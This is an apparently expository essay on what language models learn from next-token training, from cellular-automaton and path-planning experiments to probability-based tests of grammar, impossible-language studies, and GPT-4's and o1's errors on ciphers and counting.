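One experiment trained models on rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict what it would look like after 48 steps. Under one rule they soon learned to predict perfectly, and under another they made no progress at all. Under a third, rule 54, their loss fell slowly throughout training. The three rules are about equally short, but only rule 54 gave the models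 much to learn.

Conway's Game of Life illustrates what language models might be learning. In each step of the game, every cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The rule refers only to cells and their neighbours, but larger patterns soon become visible, such as blocks that stay still and "gliders" that move diagonally. Given enough time, a short program can predict the grid 1,000 steps ahead by applying the rule 1,000 times. Predicting it in less time requires shortcuts, such as recognising gliders, knowing how fast they move and remembering what happens when they collide. A program that uses these shortcuts is longer and contains many concepts that aren't in the rule.

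Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life fits their formal definition of emergence, but they found signs of the effect in another cellular automaton, rule 54. They compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that wrote out the rows in between. With more computing power, the direct model predicted better and its epiplexity, the amount of structure it had absorbed, rose. Past a certain amount of computing power, the other model suddenly did much better with a much lower epiplexity, probably because it had learned to apply the rule step by step. The direct model apparently learned more about the patterns because it could not run the full calculation.

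Contrary to a common argument, a model trained to match its data can contain something that was not in the process that produced the data. In a detective story, the author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards, so the reader has to make an inference that the author never made. One experiment tested this with tables of probabilities like the one for "dog", "man" and "bites", but with eight symbols. A program used the full table to generate a sequence of symbols, so it never had to estimate anything. The models were given the table with parts missing, followed by the sequence, and had to predict each symbol in turn. To predict well, they had to use the probabilities they were given and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. After training, their loss matched that of a predictor that does both.

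That is good evidence that next-token training can produce an inference procedure that the source of the text never used. Epiplexity alone is weaker evidence, because it measures the length of what a model has learned, whether that is an inference procedure or a long list of capital cities.

The order of the data also affects how much a model can learn from it. In Shannon's theory, the total surprisal of two items is the same whichever comes first, but order can matter a great deal for a predictor with limited time. Yudkowsky's list, for example, would be much easier to predict if each product came after its primes. Finzi and colleagues tested a milder case with chess games. They trained some models on the moves followed by the final position, which can be worked out from the moves. They trained others on the final position first, so that these models had to predict the moves that led to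 it. The second order was harder to predict and had a higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the models trained on the second order were about as good at chess puzzles as the others, but much better at judging which side was ahead.

### Whether training finds the computation

A harder order is useful only if the model can learn it in training. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* describes a simple task on which this training fails. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan drew maps in which several separate paths lead out from a central point. The model is given all the links in random order, then the centre as its starting point and the end of one path as its goal, and has to write the path between them. An easy method is to trace the links back from the goal to the centre, since only one route leads there.

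Transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, were trained on up to 200,000 of these maps until they fitted the training examples perfectly. On new maps of the same shape, they did no better than choosing a path at random, which with five paths means being right about one time in five. The largest transformer, GPT-2 Large, also failed, even though it had already learned from ordinary text.

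This happens because of how next-token training works. When the model predicts the third point on a path, the training text has already shown it the second, so it only has to find the link that starts there and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. The trick works for every point except the first one after the centre, where the model has to identify which path leads to the goal. Once the model has learned the trick, only that first point still rewards planning. It provides a poor training signal, because a method that gets one link wrong usually gives the wrong answer and so scores no better than a guess.

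The researchers checked this explanation in three ways. When they started the models on a path chosen at random, the models nearly always followed it to the end, even if it led away from the goal. When they trained models to write the path backwards from the goal, even models trained from scratch learned the task, because each point then follows from the one before. They also hid the earlier points of the answer during training, which made the trick impossible. Most models then couldn't learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier maps they learned to solve new ones as well. This last result is the most informative, because writing the path backwards amounts to writing out the intermediate steps, so success there doesn't show that a model could find the first point in one pass. The models trained with hidden answers did find it on those easier maps, so the original failure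 there came from the training and not from the transformer.

This objection differs from the popular one that small errors add up. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each token, it has about an 87% chance of making at least one in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that such a model may still have learned a good plan, and that other software could catch its errors and let it try again. In their task, the model has not learned a good plan, so this remedy would not help.

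The later experiment with incomplete probability tables was more successful, probably because the model got feedback on partial progress. Even a rough estimate of a missing probability improves many predictions a little, so training can refine it step by step. On the maps, a half-learned method doesn't improve the predictions. Ordinary text contains both kinds of problem. It also contains many worked solutions, with the steps written out in an order that makes each one easy to predict. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own steps and never sees the right first half of the answer, so it can't use that half as a shortcut to predict the rest.

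### An experiment that could settle it

Theorems about what a transformer could compute don't establish what it learns to compute from text. Researchers might find out by training base models on ordinary text with a small share of guest-list puzzles mixed in, perhaps one line in 10,000, and then testing them on new puzzles. For puzzles of moderate size, a computer can find the exact probability that the first guest comes, and researchers could compare it with the probability the model gives.

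In the best test puzzles, a tiny change to the wording would change the answer a lot. If we change "If Dan comes, Ann comes" to "If Ann comes, Dan comes", the words are the same, but only 10 lists now obey the rules and Ann comes in 4 of them, so the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.40. A model might handle a change this simple with a rough rule of thumb, such as that people named after "if" are less likely to come. So the researchers would also need puzzles in which the change affects Ann only through a chain of other guests, with longer chains than any in the training text.

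A program that relied on partial matches should do badly on those chains, however many puzzles it had seen. A model that had learned to combine the rules within a single pass should succeed up to some length and then fail. If it could handle much longer chains when allowed to write out its steps, that would be strong evidence that it was using those steps. If models failed even on short chains, the researchers could hide parts of the answer during training, as Bachmann and Nagarajan did, to test whether the fault lay with the transformer or with next-token training. They would have to look inside a successful model to identify the procedure it had learned.

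## What probabilities reveal about grammar and word order

To work out who will come to a party, a model has to distinguish "If Dan comes, Ann comes" from "If Ann comes, Dan comes", which contain the same words in a different order. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that word statistics couldn't even distinguish an English sentence from a jumble. He gave two examples:

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
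2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

English speakers recognise the first as grammatical, although it is nonsense, and the second as ungrammatical. Chomsky assumed that nobody had ever used either sentence, or any part of them, in English. He concluded that any statistical model would have to treat them as equally remote from English.

Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that this argument rests on a hidden assumption that a statistical model must give zero probability to anything absent from its training data. A model that uses raw counts does, but a model can instead reserve some probability for unseen events. Alan Turing and I. J. Good had devised a way to do this that was in print by 1953.

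Pereira tested Chomsky's claim with a bigram model that doesn't store a probability for every pair of words. Instead, each word leads to 16 hidden classes with various probabilities, and each class leads to possible next words:

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(y | c), summed over the classes c

Here x is the previous word and y is the next one. Even if "green ideas" never occurs in the training text, the model can link "green" to the same classes as other adjectives, and those classes can make nouns like "ideas" probable next words. The classes also keep the model small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a full table of word pairs would have 2.5 billion entries, while the class model needs about 1.6 million. After training on newspaper text, the class model made Chomsky's first sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the second.

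Chomsky's claim is therefore false as he stated it. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) offers a more charitable reading, that he meant a probability model can't describe grammar unless it has some way to generalise beyond its training data. Pereira's result is compatible with this reading, since the hidden classes are a way to generalise.

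But the class model looks back only one word, so it can't connect "key" with the verb in "The key to the cabinets is on the table". Counting longer sequences helps only a little. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items, words such as "ever" that need a suitable context, usually a negative one. "Nobody has ever left" is fine, but "Somebody has ever left" isn't. Averaged over many languages, models that counted sequences of up to five words gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 63.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. They had particular difficulty with Turkish, which expresses negation with part of a word rather than a separate word.

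### Messages and mistakes

Two sentences that differ in one small respect, one of them grammatical and the other not, are called a minimal pair. Linguists use minimal pairs because a sentence's probability depends on what it says as well as on its grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set out the reasoning behind this practice. They imagine that a writer starts with a message and puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with a mistake. The probability of a string s is then

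P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all m and g

P(m) is the probability that someone wants to express the message m. The variable g is 1 if they express it grammatically and 0 if they make a mistake, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that they produce the string s, given m and g. An ungrammatical string can have a high probability because its message is common.

For example, GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". The following invented numbers would produce this result. Suppose the message that the moon is emerging has a probability of 0.001, and the message that several moons are emerging has a probability of 0.0000001, because people rarely write about several moons. Suppose also that writers get the grammar right 99% of the time and leave the "s" off the verb one time in 1,000.

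| String | Main source of its probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | 0.001 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| The moon emerge | 0.001 × 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| The moons emerge | 0.0000001 × 0.99 | 0.0000001 |

The ungrammatical string "The moon emerge" is ten times as probable as the grammatical sentence "The moons emerge", because a slip in expressing the common message about one moon is more likely than the rare message about several. But it is 990 times less probable than "The moon emerges", which expresses the same message. Comparing "The moon emerge" with "The moons emerge" reveals little about grammar, even though they differ by only one letter, because they most likely express different messages.

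Hu and colleagues show why matching the messages works. If mistakes are rare, a grammatical string s and its ungrammatical partner s′ have approximately these probabilities:

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + a constant

Here ε is the probability of a mistake. Subtracting one line from the other removes log P(m), so the difference no longer depends on how common the message is.

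The derivation assumes that the chance of a mistake doesn't vary much from one message to another, but some mistakes are unusually common. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, discuss "The key to the cabinets are on the table", an error people often make because the plural "cabinets" comes just before the verb. A model that predicts text well should give this error a higher probability than most others. The gap in probability between the correct and incorrect sentences will then be small, even if the model distinguishes them well.

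### Matched pairs and mixed lists

Hu and colleagues tested three predictions on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two base models for each language. They predicted that the two sentences in a pair would tend to be probable or improbable together because they share a message, and this was true in both languages. They also predicted that the difference in probability within a pair would correlate with the difference in how acceptable people found the two sentences, and it did. In English this correlation weakened as the messages became less similar, as the theory predicts, but the Chinese data showed no clear trend.

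The last prediction was that probability would separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once they were mixed in one list. The researchers measured separation by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the score doesn't separate the two groups, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

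The models chose the grammatical member of a minimal pair about 80% of the time, but their AUC on mixed lists never exceeded 0.75. The two measures can differ because AUC compares every grammatical sentence with every ungrammatical one, not only with its partner. Suppose a grammatical sentence about a common message has a surprisal of 20 bits and its ungrammatical partner has 30, while the figures for a rarer message are 40 and 50. The grammatical sentence has the lower surprisal in both pairs, so accuracy is 100%. But the AUC is 0.75, because the grammatical sentence has the lower surprisal in only three of the four possible comparisons. In the fourth, the grammatical sentence about the rarer message has 40 bits and the ungrammatical one about the common message has 30.

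Length makes the separation worse, because each added word multiplies the probability by another number below one. A long grammatical sentence can easily be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Hu and colleagues tried several corrections. Two of the best were to average the log probability over the tokens, and to also subtract a term for how common each token is:

score(s) = (1/N) × Σ [log P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁) − log P(wₙ)]

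N is the number of tokens, and P(wₙ) is how often the token wₙ occurs in text generally. The second correction keeps a sentence from scoring badly just because it contains rare words. Both corrections helped, but the AUC still did not exceed 0.75.

Hu and colleagues find this puzzling, because models hardly ever write ungrammatical sentences. Part of the explanation may be that, at each step of sampling, a model only has to choose among possible next words in the same context, which is more like choosing within a minimal pair than ranking unrelated sentences. After "The moon", for example, the options include "emerges" and "emerge", but not a sentence about several moons.

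### Objections to using probabilities

Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther objected in 2024 that people can judge a single sentence without comparing it with another. They argued that if a model can distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences only in carefully chosen pairs, it differs from people. They thought a good measure should have a threshold that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

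Hu and colleagues reply that their theory predicts no such threshold, even for a model that has learned the grammar perfectly, because some messages are much more common than others. They also argue that a test has to suit what it is testing, and that a Rubik's cube is a poor test of a squirrel's intelligence. This is a good defence of minimal pairs. It shows that the lack of a threshold isn't evidence that a model hasn't learned grammar, but it doesn't show that models judge sentences as people do.

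Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, made the objection more precise with an experiment on eight models. They wrote 50 ordinary sentences and changed the end of each one in four ways:

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | John was craving a glass of cold water. |
| Less common phrase | John was craving a glass of cold beer. |
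| Ungrammatical | John was craving a glass of water cold. |
| Odd in practice | John was craving a glass of cold tears. |
| Odd in meaning | John was craving a glass of cold laptops. |

In all eight models, the ungrammatical "water cold" raised surprisal compared with the ordinary sentence. If surprisal were a good sign of ungrammaticality, this increase should have been the largest, but "cold laptops" raised surprisal more in every model. "Cold tears" also raised it more in one model, and in the other seven its effect was not significantly different from that of "water cold".

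Half the models had been trained further after learning to predict text, which changes what their probabilities mean, but the four base models showed the same pattern. Leivada and colleagues compare using surprisal to detect bad grammar with using a disgusted face to detect too much salt. The face is a reliable sign if only the salt varies, but otherwise the disgust could have another cause, such as too much oregano.

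The comparison is fair, and it shows that high surprisal alone doesn't mean a sentence is ungrammatical. But the result doesn't conflict with the theory of Hu and colleagues, which allows a faulty phrasing of a common message ("water cold") to have lower surprisal than a correct phrasing of a very rare one ("cold laptops"). Leivada and colleagues accept that the models distinguish well-formed from ill-formed sentences to a good degree. It's still unclear whether the models do so because of grammar or because ill-formed sentences resemble little in their training text. Minimal pairs reduce this problem but can't remove it, since an ungrammatical phrase is usually also a rare one.

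Roni Katzir, another linguist, had made a more basic objection in 2023. According to Hu and colleagues, he wrote that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. People can recognise that a sentence is likely but ungrammatical, or unlikely but grammatical. A model is trained only on likelihood, so in his view it does not represent grammaticality separately. Probabilities can't settle this, because they would combine likelihood and grammaticality whether or not the model represented them separately.

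### Asking a model about grammar

Researchers can also ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, as linguists do with people. Dentella, Günther and Leivada did this with three models in 2023 and reported that the models were often wrong, gave different answers when asked again, and tended to say yes.

Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical gives it a different task from predicting the sentence. The researcher puts the sentence inside a longer text that ends with the question, and the model predicts whether "yes" or "no" comes next. That prediction depends on what the word "grammatical" means, how people usually answer such questions, and whether the model treats the text as a question. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never included the word "grammatical". It could have learned English grammar as well as any other model and still be unable to answer.

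Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking models questions with measuring their word probabilities directly, and found that models generally did worse when asked. The models' answers also became less consistent with their probabilities as the questions moved further from predicting the next word. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge being tested. Shah and colleagues argue more broadly that a good match between a model and people under one way of measuring may weaken or vanish under another, which applies to both methods.

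Leivada and colleagues reply that people do well when asked, so it is unfair to excuse models from the same test. The strength of this reply depends on the claim. Anyone who says that a chatbot can judge English as a person can should expect it to answer questions about English. But if the claim is only that a base model has learned to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, a wrong answer may just show that the model is bad at answering questions.

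### Separating grammar from probability

Researchers can test Katzir's claim by looking for grammaticality in a model's internal activity instead of its output. They use a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from that activity. If a probe can identify grammatical sentences without relying on how probable they are, the model represents grammaticality at least partly separately from probability.

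Wang and colleagues trained a probe on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, and on versions damaged by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. Shuffling turned "It was jolly of you to make up your mind to come" into "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come". They then tested the probe on sentences with subtler errors, whose grammaticality people had judged. The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences better than probability did, but probability did better on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed in plausibility. So the probe was not just a more accurate measure of how likely a sentence is.

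The probe also worked in languages it had not been trained on. With Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, the probe trained on English had an AUC of 0.83 in Swedish, compared with 0.66 for probability. In Russian, the probe reached 0.65, while probability scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. But probability did a little better than the probe on matched pairs in Dutch.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, carried out a more direct test on 25 models, which had between 14 million and 14 billion weights. They used an even simpler probe. When a model processes a sentence, its activity at the final punctuation mark can be written as a list of numbers. Li and Kim averaged these lists over many grammatical sentences and again over many ungrammatical ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

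θ = μ(grammatical) − μ(ungrammatical)

The result is a direction, θ, in the space of possible activity. After the lists were centred around zero, the probe classified a new sentence as grammatical if its list pointed more towards θ than away from it. Such a simple probe can learn little of the grammar on its own, so any success must come mostly from how the model organises its activity.

They first built the probe from examples in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 sets of English sentences, each with a particular kind of error. The probe succeeded on a set if it beat one built from randomly shuffled labels by at least five percentage points on average. It succeeded on 13.4% of the sets with the smallest model, Pythia-14m, and on 94.0% with Qwen3-14B. This bar was low, and individual judgments were often wrong. In five of the best models, probes built and tested on English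 averaged 66.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

Li and Kim then separated grammar from probability. They built a new probe for each test from the least probable fifth of the other grammatical sentences and the most probable fifth of the other ungrammatical ones, so that the ungrammatical sentences were more probable. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to associate low probability with good grammar and would have failed on ordinary sentences. Accuracy changed little. The largest drop in any model was 3.19 percentage points, and accuracy rose in some models. Nearly every probe that had worked before still worked, except in the smallest models.

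They also checked whether the probes were responding to general oddness. In one test, they built probes from plausible sentences and applied them to implausible ones, which were all odd whether or not they were grammatical. Accuracy fell by only 1.06 percentage points on average. In another test, they removed from θ the part it shared with directions for properties such as plausibility and truth, and the probes worked about as well as before.

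These results are good evidence against Katzir's claim that the distinction is entirely foreign to language models. Training on likelihood alone produced internal activity that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, including improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Li and Kim have not yet connected this activity to how the models represent the structure of a sentence, such as which noun goes with which verb. Probes in general can also find information that a model doesn't use when it chooses words.

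### Training on shuffled sentences

Another way to find out what models learn from word order is to scramble it before training. In 2021, Koustuv Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, then trained models on this text to fill in missing words using the words on both sides of the gap. They then trained the models further on standard language tests. The paper's title includes the scrambled phrase "Order Word Matters Pre-training for Little", which can be rearranged as "Word Order Matters Little for Pre-training".

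One explanation is that many standard tests don't require much grammar. A film review that contains "dull", "tedious" and "waste" is probably negative whatever order its words are in. If a model trained on shuffled sentences does well on such tests, that is a reason to doubt the tests, much as BERT's reliance on shared words was.

The models may also have learned more about order than the researchers intended. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues replied in 2022 with *Word Order Does Matter and Shuffled Language Models Know It*. If a program shuffles whole words before splitting them into tokens, for example, the pieces of each word stay in order, and a model can use them to learn that nearby positions are related. In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) describe the disagreement as one over how far tokenization, changes to training and position encoding let models recover word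 order from shuffled text. Before concluding that word order is unimportant, researchers need to check that they removed it and that their tests require it.

### Languages that people couldn't learn

Shuffled text also comes up in a dispute about whether models can learn languages that people can't. In a 2023 article in *The New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that systems like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Many linguists think that people are born with limits on which kinds of grammar they can learn. For example, human languages have rules about phrases, such as the subject of a sentence, but apparently none that require a word to go exactly four words after another. If a model learned both kinds of rule equally well, its success with English would be little evidence of how people learn the language.

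Kallini and colleagues tested this by altering English text in various ways and training five small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. They then measured how well the models predicted new sentences in the same version. The table shows some of the versions, with "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" as the example.

| Language | Example | Difficulty compared with English |
|---|---|---|
| A new random order for every sentence | messy his He bookshelf cleans very | Much harder |
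| The same rearrangement for all sentences of the same length | very bookshelf He messy his cleans | Harder, but less than random order |
| Rearrangement within groups of three | his He cleans bookshelf very messy | Slightly harder |
| Complete reversal | bookshelf messy very his cleans He | Slightly harder |
| Verb ending moved four words along | He clean his very messy bookshelf s | Very slightly harder |

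The unaltered or nearly unaltered English was always easiest for the models. For the counting languages, the researchers also measured how well the models predicted the displaced verb ending. The models predicted it best when it came immediately after the verb, but they also learned to predict it where the counting rules placed it.

The random order is poor evidence about learning because it makes the text itself less predictable. Six different words can be arranged in 720 orders, and no predictor could know which one the program would choose. But anyone who knew the rule could undo a fixed rearrangement, such as reversal. The chain rule lets us calculate a string's probability by taking its words in any order, so an ideal predictor would have the same total surprisal for English and for reversed English. Any difference between GPT-2's totals for the two comes from what it can readily learn.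 Kallini and colleagues suggest that it learns best when words that help predict each other are close together, as they usually are in real languages.

This doesn't mean that GPT-2 has the same limits as people. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the models learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English, and that the difficult ones were just more random or more complicated. The fixed rearrangement, for instance, needs a separate rule for every sentence length. Leivada and colleagues describe another problem, which Tim Hunter identified in 2025. In the easy version of the verb-ending language, the ending is next to the verb, while in the hard version it is further away and placed by counting. The extra difficulty could come from the distance alone. It would be fairer to compare the counting rule with one that puts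 the ending after the whole object, however many words the object contains.

Studies of other languages have given mixed results. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that GPT-2 generally learned real languages better than impossible ones, but some impossible languages were easier than some real ones. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) found almost no preference for real languages. They trained models on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892).

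Swapping neighbouring words made the language harder for GPT-2 in eight of the nine cases, while reversing the whole sentence made it harder in only two. Ziv and colleagues also found that the choice of language mattered more than the alteration. Every version of Russian and Italian, including the original, was harder than every altered version of the other seven languages. If GPT-2 had anything like a human sense of which languages are possible, one would expect the alterations to matter more than the difference between Italian and French.

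*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reported large differences in the other direction. Small GPT-2 models reached a final loss of 0.83 on ordinary English, 1.81 on reversed English and 1.63 on a version with an artificial rule for negation. The study trained only one model on each language, so it can't show how much the results vary between runs.

The three experiments that included reversed English produced different results. Kallini and colleagues found it slightly harder than English, Ziv and colleagues found it slightly easier, and in the 2026 study it more than doubled the loss. The studies used different texts and training settings. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that such choices could have reversed their results, and they argue that a good test of human-like learning shouldn't be so sensitive to them. All three studies used small versions of GPT-2, a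 design from 2019, so they reveal little about what would be difficult for current models.

*Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) argues that this kind of research is justified because nobody could ethically raise a child with only an impossible language. That is a good reason to experiment on models, if researchers can show which of the models' preferences people share. So far, the evidence doesn't support the claim that GPT-2 learns every language equally well, since it has trouble with some scrambled ones. The evidence also doesn't show that GPT-2 has the same preferences as a human learner.

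### From grammar to reasoning

Whether a model learns language as people do is a separate question from whether it reasons. A model that learned reversed English as easily as English might still solve logic puzzles in either. Grammar matters to reasoning because a model must identify a sentence's structure before it can draw the right conclusion from it. A model that ignored word order would give the same answer to a puzzle containing "If Dan comes, Ann comes" as to one containing "If Ann comes, Dan comes", and would get at least one wrong if the correct answers differ.

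Sensitivity to grammar is also some evidence that a model does more than recall text. To choose "is" after "The key to the cabinets", a model has to match the verb to the singular "key" rather than the nearer plural "cabinets". If it does this with nouns it has never seen together, it can't be copying the whole phrase from memory. This meets a modest version of the definition of reasoning, since the model combines information from different parts of a sentence in a way that works on new sentences. But agreement may take only a step or two, and a model could learn a general pattern for it without being able to follow a chain of rules about party guests.

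Good grammar doesn't show that a model can take those further steps. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense, and an invalid argument can be as grammatical as a valid one that uses the same words. A higher probability for the correct answer to a puzzle doesn't show that the model worked it out either, because that answer may just be more common in writing, and common wording can affect how well models solve problems. Researchers who want to use probabilities as evidence of reasoning need to match the alternatives for wording and content as carefully as linguists match their minimal pairs, so that only the inference gives a reason to prefer the correct one.

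## Mistakes that follow the probability of the text

GPT-4 could usually count 30 letters but not 29. Ku and colleagues report that it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and only 17% of the time when it was 29. Counting to 29 is no harder, but people write the number 30 more often. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted mistakes of this kind from the way language models are trained. (Autoregression is another name for predicting each word from the ones before it.)

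McCoy and colleagues compared language models to human bodies. People walk on two legs with a spine that evolved for four, and many of them get back pain. Language models were developed to predict internet text, and people now use them to count letters and decode messages. McCoy and colleagues expected the models' training in text prediction to affect how well they do these other tasks. They predicted that a model would do better at a common task than at an equally simple rare one, and better when the correct output is a common piece of text than when it is a strange one. They also expected a common input to help sometimes, though less.

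### Why probability matters when only one answer is right

Suppose a model has to decode a message. It needs the output that is most probable given the input, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into two factors:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is how well the output fits the coded message, and the second is how common the output is as text. With a simple cipher, only one output fits, so the first factor is zero for every other candidate and the second makes no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give a little weight to outputs that almost fit, and then the second factor can determine the answer.

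McCoy and colleagues used a cipher called rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and returns to A after Z. One message decoded to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", but GPT-4 gave the last word as "own". In rot-13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja". Moving each letter back 13 places decodes either word.

| Code | First letter | Second letter | Third letter | Word |
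|---|---|---|---|---|
| bja | b: 2 − 13 + 26 = 15, o | j: 10 − 13 + 26 = 23, w | a: 1 − 13 + 26 = 14, n | own |
| bjy | b: 2 − 13 + 26 = 15, o | j: 10 − 13 + 26 = 23, w | y: 25 − 13 = 12, l | owl |

The procedure is identical, and "owl" even saves an addition at the end.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "a bridge of their" a model gives "own" a probability of 0.5 and "owl" a probability of 0.00001, and that it has a 1% chance of confusing their codes. When it reads "bjy", the product for "owl" is 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 0.00001, and the product for "own" is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. The wrong word, "own", is therefore about 500 times as probable. For "owl" to be more probable, the chance of confusion would have to fall below about 1 in 50,000. When the code is "bja", the same 1% confusion does no harm. So the same level of decoding skill can produce nearly perfect results on expected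 words and terrible results on unexpected ones.

McCoy and colleagues claim that a system trained to predict text should behave somewhat as if it calculated these two factors, but they don't claim that models actually calculate them.

### What GPT-4 got wrong

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including ciphers, counting, sorting, multiplication and Pig Latin. For the tasks that used sentences, they took 100 from a news site as the probable set. They made a less probable set by swapping in unlikely words of the same length, and an improbable set by shuffling those sentences into strings like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-2 supplied the probabilities. GPT-4's accuracy fell with the probability of the correct answer:

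| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Forming an acronym | 76% | 67% |

Reading tokens instead of letters doesn't seem to explain why models have trouble with ciphers. GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words, and it also had trouble reversing the order of whole words, which tokens wouldn't explain.

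Encoding and decoding rot-13 are the same operation, because moving 13 places forward in a 26-letter alphabet gives the same result as moving 13 back. Yet GPT-4 got 51% right when decoding into ordinary English sentences and 21% when encoding such sentences, so it did better when the output was the common text. The probability of the input had a large effect in only one task, giving the birthdays of public figures. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the people mentioned most often online and 23% of those mentioned least. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so this is what we would expect of recall.

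The frequency of the task mattered even more than the probability of the answer.

| Common task | Accuracy | Rarer task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 1 | 82% | Decoding a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Joining the first letters of words | 76% | Joining the second letters | 3% |
| Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 | 33% | Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words alphabetically | 80% | Sorting them in reverse | 32% |

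(The common formula in the third row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.) Sorting numbers was a useful check because people mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on one order and 80% on the other, so reversing an order isn't difficult in itself.

A model with a general method for decoding could still write "own" for "owl" if word probabilities sometimes overrode the method. But it is much harder to see how such a model could decode shifts of 1 and 3 (76%) and fail almost completely at 2, so GPT-4 had probably learned the popular shifts separately.

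GPT-4's wrong answers support this. With rot-13, its answers were on average 3.4 single-character changes away from the correct sentence. With a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and some answers had nothing to do with the message. GPT-4 decoded one sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper as "To be or not to be, that is the question". It could decode rot-13 imperfectly but could hardly decode the shift of 10, so it produced text that was probable regardless of the message.

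McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) also tested Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, and found broadly the same trends. Claude 3 was a partial exception because it decoded some rare shifts well. It may have had a more general method, though it too did especially well with a shift of 13. Asking GPT-4 to work step by step raised its scores on ciphers but didn't remove the trends. McCoy and colleagues stress that they claim only that some tasks are harder for these models than others, which doesn't rule out a model eventually doing all of them.

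### A model trained to reason

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that these effects of predicting text were smaller, but still present, in o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in preview in September 2024. On ciphers, o1 got 92% right when the answer was most probable and 47% when it was least probable. It did almost as well on the least probable sentences as GPT-4 had done on ordinary ones.

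The effect of task frequency nearly disappeared for o1. On acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Scores that high can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It was also better at a shift cipher of 13 than one of 12 when the message was improbable.

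OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported how many tokens it contained. In all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more of these "thinking tokens" when the answer was improbable. The shuffled sentences contained the same words as the less probable set, so longer answers can't explain much of the difference. o1 also used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, though it got nearly all of both right.

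The improvement is greatest on the rare tasks, where GPT-4 had looked most like a system relying on recall. This suggests that o1 could usually apply a general method, but that the probability of the text still interfered with it. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes of this interference. Each step in the chain of thought is itself generated text, so it has the same bias towards common wording. And if o1 in effect chooses among several chains, it may select one that ends in a plausible sentence.

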